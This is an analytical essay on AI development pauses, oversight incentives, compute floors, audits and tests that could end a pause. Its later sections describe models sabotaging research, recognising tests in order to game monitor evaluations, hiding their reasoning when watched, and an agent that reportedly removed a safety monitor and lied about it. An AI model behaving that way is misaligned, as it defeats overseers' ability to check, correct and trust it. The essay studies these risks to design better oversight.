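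Barnett fears that an AI ban would last for decades, but he also expects countries to have an enormous incentive to break it, which makes a long ban less likely. Bans on human cloning have been fairly easy to keep because few people want cloned children. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests lasted partly because governments could move their tests underground and still develop weapons. Companies and governments would want advanced AI much more than anyone wants cloning, and a strict pause would leave them without a substitute. Barnett's fear seems most realistic for a ban backed by tight control over chips, because such a ban would be hard to evade.

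Recombinant DNA research avoided this outcome mainly because scientists resumed work under strict rules. Their experiments in contained laboratories supplied much of the evidence that persuaded the NIH to relax those rules. If they had stopped until somebody proved the research safe, they would have had far less evidence.

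## Would companies adopt costly oversight during a pause and keep it afterwards?

Biologists adopted weakened bacteria in 1976 because the NIH would not allow certain experiments without them. No agency has that kind of power over AI companies, so a company considering a costly oversight method has to think mainly about its competitors. A small example shows how a pause changes the company's decision.

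### Two companies and a fifth of their computing power

Suppose two companies with equal computing power compete for $90 billion a year in profit, which they split in proportion to the computing power each can use to build and run models. An oversight scheme takes a fifth of a company's computing power. If only one company uses the scheme, it has 80 units left to its rival's 100, and earns $40 billion to the rival's $50 billion. If both or neither use it, each earns $45 billion.

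Skipping the scheme also leads to accidents. Suppose these accidents turn customers and governments against the whole industry, so that each company that skips the scheme costs both companies $3 billion a year on average.

| What the companies do | Yearly profit before and after a pause | Yearly profit during a pause, if spare chips win no customers |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the scheme | $45 billion each | $45 billion each |
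| One uses it and one skips it | $37 billion for the user, $47 billion for the skipper | $42 billion each |
| Both skip it | $39 billion each | $39 billion each |

Without a pause, a company whose rival uses the scheme earns $45 billion by using it too and $47 billion by skipping it. If the rival skips it, the company earns $37 billion by using it and $39 billion by skipping it. Skipping earns $2 billion more either way, so both companies skip the scheme. Each then earns $39 billion, which is $6 billion less than if both had used it.

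During a pause, a company can't use the fifth it saves by skipping the scheme to train a better model. If it also can't use that fifth to win customers in any other way, each company keeps half the market, and using the scheme is worth $3 billion more than skipping it, whatever the rival does. When the pause ends, a company can again use the saved fifth to win $5 billion of business, so both have the same reason to skip the scheme as before.

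Companies could keep the scheme after the pause if these numbers changed. If researchers reduced the share of a company's computing power that the scheme uses from a fifth to less than an eighth, a company that used it alone would lose less than $3 billion of business and would keep the scheme. Companies would also keep it if people learned during the pause that the accidents were worse than they had thought and would cost each company more than $5 billion, or if a law made skipping the scheme cost more than $2 billion.

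Companies compete for years, so each might keep the scheme for fear that dropping it would lead the other to drop it too. Suppose one company drops it secretly and its rival takes a year to notice. The first company gains $2 billion that year. Then the rival drops the scheme too, and the first company loses $6 billion in every later year. The first company can expect to come out ahead only if it thinks the competition will end within about 16 months. That would be a strange expectation in most industries, but some AI companies think a lead in automated research could soon become decisive.

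In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a more general contest of this kind, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If either gets too far ahead of safety, both risk a shared disaster. Racing is the only possible outcome when the risk of disaster, the pace of safety and the firms' profits are low, and holding back is the only one when all three are high. In between, either can happen. Holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, which plays the same role as the year's delay in the example.

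### How strong the pull of competition is

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies during the takeoff period. If the three chose one speed together, they would accept an extra month of delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A company choosing alone would require a reduction of at least 0.083, or 33 times as much.

He breaks the larger figure into three parts. A company's preference for earlier profits accounts for 0.0025. Another 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard it causes, since its two rivals bear the rest. The remaining 0.075 comes from competition to lead the market, in which arriving a year earlier multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Under a common rule, the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would be about 6% instead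 of 75%.

Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. His figures therefore can't prove that competition makes real companies hurry, but they show how strong it must be to explain such haste when the danger is that great. In his model, a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. That incentive would be just as strong when a pause ended.

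### Where the chips and the people would go

A company that stops training can use the freed chips and staff to serve customers, build new products, research training methods, or do safety research. Serving customers could use many of the chips. In his paper on safety compute, Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that serving paying customers made up at most 27% to 38% of the company's spending on computing power. Anthropic describes its chips as a single pool that it can move between uses, and says that demand has historically exceeded its supply.

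In the example, a company that skipped oversight during a pause could still win some of the $5 billion by serving more customers. But adopting the scheme pays as long as skipping it wins less than $3 billion. Customers probably value extra computing power less as they get more of it. Gan assumes that four times as much computing power is worth only twice as much to them. If so, a company that has just stopped training can spare a fifth of its chips more easily than one that is still training.

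During a pause, a company would find it harder to redirect its staff than its chips. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the researchers who make models more capable tend to have the highest status in a company and long-standing connections there, so they can organise opposition to a pause. They could also leave and take what they know to a rival that hasn't paused. Many own shares, which would lose value if people expected less from the company. A company that expects these problems has a strong reason never to pause.

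The post recommends warning staff early, keeping an up-to-date plan for reorganising the company, and offering paid leave to staff who are unhappy with the pause. Commenters suggested paying staff mainly in cash and giving each employee a second role in case a pause began. One commenter was less worried, because software companies routinely move people between very different teams and the staff who keep servers running hardly care what the servers are for. Anthropic's transfers of product engineers and researchers to safety work in 2026 suggest this commenter was largely right.

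A coordinated pause would also reduce the risk of staff leaving, since researchers couldn't join a leading rival to keep training models, though they could still join a company outside the agreement. Those who stayed might research training methods, unless the pause covered that too.

An inspector could fairly easily tell whether a cluster was serving customers or training a model, but would find it much harder to tell research on training methods from safety research. Suppose one team retrains a small model to be less sycophantic and another retrains a copy of it to write better code. Both teams use the same kind of chips for half an hour and run nearly the same program. The runs differ in their training examples and in how they score the result, so an inspector would have to read the examples and the scoring code to tell them apart.

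Even then, one experiment can advance both safety and capabilities. A team that stops agents from cheating on their training tasks makes them safer, but probably also better at real work. A team that makes a monitor faster may have found a way to make every model faster. The company could choose the safety projects most useful for its next model without lying to the inspector, and it would have good reason to do so during a pause that was due to end.

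### The case that research during a pause would fail

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, written after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, recounts a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a main contributor at a group called Anima Labs. The supporter came out of it more wary of pausing. Antra, who also thinks AI development is too fast, calls it "a pipe dream" that scientists would use a pause to work out a safe transition, for four reasons:

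- Anyone who broke the pause would gain an enormous advantage.
- AI is useful in secret. A country gets little from a weapon that nobody knows it has, but a hidden AI system can do valuable work every day.
- Politics would make it almost impossible to lift the pause, and people would foresee this.
- A pause would push AI systems and people into treating each other as adversaries, which might rule out alignment methods that depend on cooperation.

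The third reason concerns whether companies would develop oversight, since a company that expects never to train a stronger model has little reason to spend money on learning to supervise one. But the supporter's critics in the comments thought people would want to end the pause once they had good reason to trust the AI systems. The fourth depends on how AI systems would understand a pause. One commenter pointed out that existing systems would keep running and might not want a dangerous successor either.

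The longest argument in the comments was about cheating. Antra doubts that anyone could regulate training for more than three or four years without defections, and probably expects a shorter period. Few outsiders look for better training methods because they assume the leading companies will find them first. If the leaders had to pause, the outsiders would have a real chance of finding them. One commenter replied that nobody can hide a data centre that uses several gigawatts, and that the leading companies were more likely to refuse to cooperate at all than to cheat in secret. Another guessed that the chips governments can track outnumber those they can't by about a hundred to one.

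Antra answered that people can work on new model designs with far less power, perhaps "many megawatts", which they could conceal. A commenter saw no reason why banning large runs would make such research more profitable, since companies already do as much of it as is profitable. This seems right about the leading companies, but it doesn't address antra's point that outsiders would profit from the research during a pause because the leaders could no longer outpace them. The commenter accepted that inspectors would have to watch for ever smaller clusters.

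Antra also asked how companies would come to use any safety methods researchers found. Those training models in secret have already broken the rules, so they would adopt a method only if it was cheap and convincing. A commenter explained that researchers could develop a method on one model and test it on stronger ones, up to the limit the agreement allowed. Such tests could show that the method works, but companies like the two in the example would still gain by skipping it, and nobody in the exchange offered a way to change that.

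### What companies did with earlier promises

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a "superalignment" team to do the work, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

This promise covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by then, so it was smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is 5% of its total a year later and less than 0.1% after four years. The announcement also didn't specify how much the team would get each year.

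Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to the pledged 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI broke up the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He did not publish figures that would have let outsiders check whether OpenAI had kept the pledge.

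A 2025 OpenAI clause explicitly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor does without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours paraphrases this as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which leaves out OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

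A clause like this could help hold an agreement together. Each company has a reason to keep its safeguards if it knows that its rivals will respond when it drops one, as in the repeated version of the example. But when there are many developers, the clause works against adoption, because the most careless one can trigger everyone else's exceptions. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its conditions have been met.

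Anthropic made the strongest of these promises in 2023, when it pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. A commenter on the post about employee incentives, apparently an Anthropic employee, wrote that the company had discussed what it would do in that case. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it had dropped the pledge. Without a significant lead over its competitors, the company would no longer commit to pausing. It replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

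Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. A company in the example would reason in much the same way if its rival skipped the scheme. The argument may well be correct, but it also means that a company would keep a promise to adopt costly oversight only while doing so didn't put it too far behind its rivals.

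Both companies held back some training later in 2026 without a pledge that required it, so they will do more after an alarming incident than their record of promises suggests. That record is a better guide to what they will do when nothing has gone wrong and rivals are catching up, as would probably be the case some months after a pause. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released Astra even though testers had told it that they could not tell whether the model was safe.

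### Reserving computing power for safety

A compute floor would replace such promises with a rule that covers every company. Lifland and colleagues see their pause as a stopgap, which the government could replace with their suggested floors of 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Companies could then resume some training but could not use the safety share for racing. In the two-company example, a company that must spend its fifth on oversight would gain nothing by skipping the scheme.

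Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors with extensive access inside each company confirm that it has published all the code and results from its safety computing power, with limited exceptions. The auditors then wouldn't have to distinguish safety research from capability research. A company could still use that computing power for capability research, but its rivals would get the results too. Outside experts could also notice a project that obviously had nothing to do with safety.

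Gan gives some support to the idea that publication weakens the race. If every company published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and in his model they would slow to the pace set by a common rule. He stresses that this is an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Lifland and colleagues' rule would also leave the remaining 5% of computing power secret. Some oversight research is also poorly suited to publication, because someone who wants an agent to evade a monitor would learn a lot from the monitor's code.

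Besides slowing research, a 70% floor for customers keeps companies from taking the computing power for safety out of their customers' share. Gan tests a rule that makes three racing companies spend 25% of their computing power on safety and lets them divide the rest freely. They respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, because in his model they care only about the eventual prize. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. By Gan's equations, it would have fallen to about 46% if the companies had kept research at 50%, so the extra research cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. Real companies need revenue and would not abandon their customers, but without the floor they could still take part of the safety share from them.

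The same thing happens when safety research becomes more productive. If a month of research yielded 25% more safety knowledge and companies kept their old speed, the risk would fall to 63%, but in Gan's model the racing companies speed up and the risk is 66%. A successful pause could therefore give companies better oversight methods that they would later use partly to go faster.

In the other paper, Gan examines whether safety compute should come from customers or from capability research, assuming that a regulator can enforce any division of the chips. Taking chips from research removes about 25% more hazard than taking the same number from customers, because stronger models then arrive when researchers know more about safety. But slower research also makes customers wait longer for the finished system.

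The better choice therefore depends on what happens after the takeoff period. If all the chips freed from capability research can then serve customers, delay loses a lot of services, and taking chips from customers removes about a third more hazard for the same loss of services. Taking chips from research removes about a third more if none of the freed chips can serve customers. In Gan's main case, the two options break even at a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff period. Research also becomes the better source when the safety programme is large, because customers value their remaining chips more. Anthropic's accounts also point to taking chips from research. Gan calculates that a company should do so if it spends at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than paying customers.

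Lifland and colleagues' floors go further. Starting from Gan's usual shares, they would raise safety from 5% to 25% and customers from 45% to 70%, all taken from capability research. Gan's result would support taking much of the safety share from research, but that doesn't require giving customers another 25 points. The increase for customers is meant to slow capabilities.

Gan also finds that safety research should get more chips relative to customers early in the takeoff period, because knowledge gained early protects from then on. In his main case, the ratio of safety to customer chips should fall by at least 10% a month while both can be adjusted freely. A floor that never changed would give up this advantage. However, Gan finds that a regulator who must set constant shares before knowing how safety research works loses little compared with one who sets them with that knowledge. The exception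 is when safety research also advances capabilities, and that is when the regulator would have most trouble enforcing the rule.

A company could meet a research floor with unambitious projects that use many chips, and the floor wouldn't make it apply what it finds. A regulator would also have to decide how to count monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If monitoring for customers counted as customer use, it could take nearly 12 of the 70 points. If it counted as safety research, it would take more than half of the 25 points and leave much less for finding new methods.

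Current spending is far below any of these floors. Gan cites an Anthropic figure that about 6% of research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. In 2024, a group led by Yoshua Bengio called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

### Evaluators, audits and liability

Embedded evaluators could make it harder to drop a safeguard secretly. In the two-company example, if the rival learned of the change within a month, the first company would gain about $170 million before the rival responded and then lose $500 million every month. For the rival to find out this way, evaluators would have to tell it or publish enough for it to work out that the safeguard was gone. Evaluators' current agreements with companies are voluntary and let the companies withhold some evidence. A company that wanted to abandon an expensive method could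 also decline to renew its agreement, though its rivals would probably suspect the reason.

Mandatory audits would remove that choice, but they would also need penalties. If an audit had a 50% chance of catching a company that skipped the scheme in the example, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to make skipping unprofitable on average. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to audits and other safety controls but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. The audits might still reduce risk by increasing companies' safety efforts, but each company would gain as much as before by going faster.

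If companies can choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient to win business. A government could assign auditors instead, or pay them from a levy on the companies. The government would still need auditors who understood the work, and many of the best candidates work for the companies being audited.

Liability would instead make companies pay for the harm they cause to others. In the example, a company that skips the scheme does $3 billion of damage to itself and another $3 billion to its rival. If it had to compensate the rival, skipping would cost it $6 billion and win it only $5 billion of business. Each company would then use the scheme whether or not the other did, and no inspector would have to judge their research.

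Real accidents would be harder to settle this way. If an AI agent attacks a company's systems, a court can work out the company's losses, but it may not be able to decide whether the oversight scheme would have prevented the attack, and the developer could argue that it wouldn't have. Liability is weakest for the disasters that most worry supporters of a pause, because no company could pay for an irreversible loss of control, and courts might no longer exist to order payment.

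Gan's model includes a case that resembles perfect liability, in which each company takes into account all the hazard its research adds for the three companies, instead of only a third of it. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, but stays well above the 6% under a common rule because the companies are still competing for the same prize. This case leaves out losses to everyone outside the three companies, so a law that also covered those losses could reduce the risk further if companies believed they would have to pay.

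### Would a slowdown mainly serve the leading companies?

Some critics think companies would keep to a pause because it would be good business. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), first published by The Conversation, suggests several ways the leading companies could benefit. A voluntary slowdown might put off strict laws such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller competitors, especially Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The leaders could also use the time to earn back what they had spent on existing models. The article also suggests that a safety pause would be a convenient excuse if progress were slowing anyway.

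The last suggestion fits the evidence from 2026 badly, since Anthropic delayed a training run while its progress was, by METR's estimate, speeding up. The others are more plausible. An oversight scheme that takes a fifth of a company's chips burdens large and small companies equally, but one that needs a hundred security engineers burdens a small company much more. The leading companies would have a say in which kind of standard governments adopted.

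The companies' supporters can reply that a self-interested reason to slow down doesn't make the safety reason false. A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind its competitors. 80,000 Hours points out that a month's pause would now put OpenAI about a month behind, but could put it several months behind once a rival's AI did all of the rival's research. And if a common slowdown is profitable, companies are more likely to keep to it, which is what the two companies in the example need.

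The critics may be right about the effect on competition, and that effect may reduce risk. In Gan's model, two racing companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% risk of catastrophe, three companies put in 50% and face 75%, and four put in 95% and face 81%. With fewer rivals, each company gains less by getting ahead and bears more of the danger it creates. The figures depend heavily on how Gan fits the contest, and he assumes that each company's chips stay the same as others join.

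The drawback of this result is that it would give power to two companies, which might then have less reason to improve their oversight or to tell the public how it was failing. A government could avoid some of the problem by applying floors and audits only to companies near the frontier, which would spare smaller developers the expense until they caught up. It could also reserve part of the freed computing power for published safety research, so that the leaders couldn't use a pause simply to make money. The customer-only pause that Lifland and colleagues propose as a first step would instead give the companies more computing power to sell.

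## Can the end of a pause be tied to proof of better oversight?

The two companies in the earlier example dropped their oversight scheme once they could use the saved chips to win business again. A resumption condition, a test that companies must pass before restarting paused development, could change that. Suppose neither company may train a stronger model until it shows that its oversight works. A company that skips the scheme then saves a fifth of its chips but is left with its old model while its rival trains a stronger one. The condition also gives companies a reason to develop better oversight methods, because they can't resume development without passing the test.

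Anyone who wants to tie the end of a pause to proof of better oversight has to decide what starts the pause, what a company must show to end it, who judges the evidence, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Most proposals are much clearer about how the pause would begin than about how it would end.

### Conditions from campaigners and forecasters

In 2023, Anson Ho and others wrote about conditional pauses, which begin only when an agreed sign of danger appears. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, would have chosen to have the whole world pause at once, but he was less sure about a partial pause that some developers ignored. As a compromise, he supported policies under which a company promises to stop if tests find dangerous abilities that its safeguards can't handle. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and has since dropped it. The company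 set its own thresholds and judged its own safeguards.

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants governments to bar the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers can guarantee their safety. No developer would ever meet this condition if it were read literally. Nobody can guarantee the safety of an airliner either, and regulators accept a very small chance of a crash.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Both conditions depend on people's opinions, so somebody would have to decide how to measure them. If broad agreement meant nine experts in ten, slightly more than a tenth of the experts could keep the ban in place indefinitely. The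 public might also reject superintelligence for reasons unrelated to oversight, such as fear for their jobs.

The AI Futures Project's writers discuss two plans for governments. Under Plan S, countries would ban the development of powerful AI until there is a science of how to build it safely. The researchers who drafted a treaty for this admit that the political will does not exist yet. Plan A is the project's own proposal, AI 2040, which Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes as a temporary pause by the United States and China so that the industry can build "some scaffolding around safe development". In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the project, Westover (2026) says that under either plan governments should make an overall judgement about speed, based partly on the risks of particular models. This lets them weigh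 everything relevant, but it gives companies no fixed standard to work towards.

### Conditions from the companies

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

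The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main guidelines. Developers should monitor agents live and pause a run automatically when something serious happens. They should store records of agents' work where nobody can alter them, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model. A company could meet nearly all of them with existing methods, so requiring them before a coordinated pause ends would encourage companies to adopt oversight much more than to develop it.

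By 18 November OpenAI had begun using safety cases. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Both the internal advisory group that may review these decisions and the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees them belong to OpenAI.

Pachocki's proposed limits would instead require something nobody has yet, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would know they had reached a limit partly from a model's perplexity. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this figure. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, and 0.69 is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as unsure about the next token as a person guessing a coin toss.

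A company can compute this figure during pretraining, long before the model has learned to carry out tasks, and stop training when the figure reaches a limit. This gives a much earlier warning than testing the finished system.

Comparing companies is harder. A token can be a short or long piece of text, depending on how a company splits it. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total log loss of 200. A company that splits the text into 250 tokens reports 0.8 per token, and one that splits it into 200 tokens reports 1.0. Dividing by characters would fix this, but companies also test on different text. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed portion of its internal code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). A common limit would need an outside body to keep a secret test set, run every company's model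 on it, and replace the text before it leaked into training data.

Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, the limit might hardly have affected OpenAI until late 2025, while reinforcement learning was making its models far more capable. Pachocki lists this gap among the metric's weaknesses and proposes using other measurements too, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

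He was less specific about the limits themselves. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. According to The Free Press Journal, he wants a series of limits, each with its own requirements. A series would let developers set the first limit without knowing what the last one should be.

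Amodei's second essay proposes legislation that would include, in words Lifland quotes, "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The government would do the blocking with licensed outside testers, following a defined process so that its decisions were not arbitrary. That process would determine what counts as a corresponding improvement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reads Amodei as believing that excellent operations and moderate caution can make AI's risks acceptable. On that view, better security and wider monitoring might be enough for a company to pass a threshold without any new oversight method.

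Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop entirely if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though he believes it can be. Anthropic would again judge its own evidence.

| Proposal | What starts the stop | What would end it | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's compromise | A company's tests find dangerous abilities | Safeguards that match them | Mainly the company | The company stays stopped |
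| PauseAI | A ban, at once | Guaranteed safety | An international agency | The ban continues |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | A ban, at once | Scientific agreement and public support | Not specified | The ban continues |
| Plan S | An international agreement | A science of building powerful AI safely | Governments | The ban continues |
| Plan A | An agreement between the United States and China | Better foundations for safe development | Governments | Governments decide |
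| OpenAI's training guidelines | Every frontier reinforcement learning run | Safety documentation, ideally a safety case | OpenAI | The run waits |
| Pachocki's limits | A model reaches a shared limit | A milestone in monitoring | Not specified | Developers stay below the limit |
| Amodei's principle | A model passes a capability threshold | Matching gains in safety and security | The government, with licensed testers | The model probably goes ahead |

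The last row differs from the others because the government could block a model only if it presented an unacceptable risk. Officials who were unsure about the risk would struggle to justify blocking the model.

Half of these proposals name no independent judge. One candidate for the role is a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It would know the subject well, but each member might judge the others leniently in the hope of the same treatment later.

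### How a safety case could rest on debate

A safety case covers a system only in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. An argument that a model is safe for answering customers' questions therefore doesn't cover the same model doing AI research. At the end of a pause, a company would have to argue that its oversight will still work on a model that nobody has built yet and whose abilities are unknown.

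A company might make a good case for training a model in isolation, without relying on oversight, if it showed that the model could not reach the internet, copy itself or damage anything important. OpenAI's August restart depended heavily on this kind of containment. A government that wanted the pause to produce better oversight would therefore have to ask for evidence about oversight specifically.

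In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, sketched what such an argument could look like for debate, in which two models expose each other's errors to a human judge. They imagined an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results that nobody can check. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest, and the argument that this is safe enough needs four claims to hold:

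1. **The agent has become good at debate.** The company would show that further training no longer improves its play and that testers can't draw better play out of it. Researchers still lack a dependable way to rule out that the agent deliberately avoids some strategies during training, which would keep the training from ever rewarding them.
2. **An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.** This needs a proof that honesty is the winning strategy under the rules, and experiments confirming that human judges reward it. One unsolved problem is that a dishonest debater may split a false claim into so many steps that nobody can find the wrong one, even if everyone suspects it is there. Judges may also make consistent mistakes that a debater can learn to exploit.
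3. **The agent stays honest in use.** The company would keep training it through debate on samples of its real work and watch for changes. Researchers would still need to show that the agent could not do serious damage between two rounds of training.
4. **The company can tolerate some errors.** For research, it would have to show that a few false results could not cause a disaster. That may be reasonable for a literature review but not for an agent with control over the company's monitoring system, where a single wrong action could be irreversible.

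The sketch is useful because each claim can be researched separately. A pause could last until evaluators accepted all four claims, and everyone would know which ones were delaying the restart. But the claim that good debaters are honest depends partly on a mathematical proof, which nobody can promise by a given date. In experiments by Engels and colleagues, debate succeeded about half the time against a considerably stronger model, which suggests that current evidence would not be enough to end the pause.

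### A test with a pass mark

Outside evaluators could test an oversight method directly instead of relying on arguments that it works. Suppose companies want to restart training, and the method is meant to let people check software that AI agents write but nobody has time to read. The evaluators collect 120 programs, plant a serious hidden flaw in 59, and leave the other 61 sound. Reviewers then use the method to judge every program without knowing which ones are flawed.

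The method passes if the reviewers find all 59 flaws and wrongly reject no more than two of the sound programs. Without the limit on false alarms, reviewers could pass by rejecting everything. Finding all 59 flaws would show, with 95% confidence, that the method catches more than 95% of such flaws, because a method that caught exactly 95% would find all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or a little under 5%. Likewise, no more than two false alarms among 61 sound programs would show, with the same confidence, that the method wrongly rejects fewer than 10% of sound programs.

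A method that catches 99% of flaws would still often fail this test, because it would find all 59 only 55% of the time. A test with 153 planted flaws and three permitted misses would protect equally well against bad methods, and the 99% method would pass it 93% of the time. If reviewers needed 15 minutes for each verdict, judging 153 flawed programs and as many sound ones would take about 77 hours. That is a tiny burden compared with the pause, so evaluators have little excuse for a small test that leaves everyone unsure.

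A 95% catch rate may still be too low. If an agent planted 20 flaws and the oversight method had an independent 5% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 64% of the time. The company would almost certainly catch at least one of the others and could then search the rest of the agent's work. That is good enough if one missed flaw does limited harm and the method has no consistent blind spot that an agent could discover and use every time.

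### How a company could pass without better oversight

A company could retake the test until it passed by luck. A method that catches only 90% of flaws has about one chance in 500 of finding all 59. But Anthropic's agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem in two days. If a company tested 150 methods that each catch 90% of flaws, there is a 26% chance that at least one would pass. With the larger test, that chance falls to about 1.4%. Evaluators could also require the company to register one method in advance and use new programs for every attempt.

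Evaluators could make the test easier without changing the pass mark. Suppose a method always catches obvious flaws but only 70% of subtle ones. If a fifth of the planted flaws are subtle, it catches 94% overall and has a 3% chance of passing the small test. If only one in twenty is subtle, it catches 98.5% and has a 41% chance of passing. The method would be no better, but the evaluators could truthfully announce that the standard had not changed.

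A small change of wording has a similar effect. If the rule asked for an observed catch rate of 95%, reviewers could miss three flaws out of 60. A method that catches 90% of flaws would then pass 14% of the time, up from 0.2%. A company might also persuade the evaluators, after the results came in, that some missed flaws were not serious. OpenAI judged that everything its new monitor missed in its replay test was of low severity. That may have been correct, but OpenAI wanted to restore access to the model. A fair test would set the severity of every flaw before anyone saw which ones the reviewers had missed.

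Another limitation of planted flaws is that a model trying to deceive people may hide its own flaws better than evaluators hide the planted ones. Evaluators could instead give agents ordinary-looking tasks in which cheating is tempting and measure how much of the cheating the method catches. This works only if the agents behave as they would in real work. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time.

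Suppose the method catches all careless cheating but only 80% of carefully hidden cheating. A model could make the method look better than it is by cheating carelessly whenever it recognised a test and hiding its cheating the rest of the time. If it recognised half the tests, evaluators would measure a catch rate of 90%, and the method would have a 0.2% chance of passing the small test. If it recognised nine in ten, they would measure 98%, and the chance of passing would be 30%. So a failing method would look more successful as models got better at recognising tests, even though it would still catch only 80% of cheating in real use.

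A model might also not cheat when it recognises a test. Evaluators would then have too few cases to score, and a company could present the lack of cheating as good news. To address part of this, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. If the threshold were recognising one test in ten, Astra would be far over it. But evaluators rely partly on what a model writes to tell whether it has recognised a test, and Astra writes less when it can tell that someone is reading. Pachocki expects this to get worse as models become more aware of being tested or trained and current auditing methods become less effective.

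Evaluators could make tests harder for models to recognize by mixing them into the real work that existing models continue to do during a pause. They would also need to prevent agents from accessing the software that tests them. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it.

Even an honest pass on an oversight test is evidence only about models that already exist. A cautious rule would therefore let companies resume for one limited increase in capability, then make them repeat the test on the new model before they used it for research or trained a stronger one. Evaluators could start testing the day training ended, and if the old oversight method failed on the new model, only the next step would have to stop.

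### Safety cases or a cap on research computing

In his essay, Westover argues against a version of these ideas that he calls safety-case-based pacing. Under this system, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has answered their concerns. He has two large objections.

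One is that deployment is only part of the danger, because an AI company with poor security can invent a dangerous training method and have it stolen even if it never builds the model. He thinks waiting for a warning would be a mistake even if people had a magic box that always identified dangerous deployments correctly. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might not work as well as expected. Slowing down now also does more to persuade rivals than promising to stop later. If only deployment could lead to a halt, companies would have a reason to avoid deploying models or running revealing tests on them, which would leave the public less aware of what AI can do.

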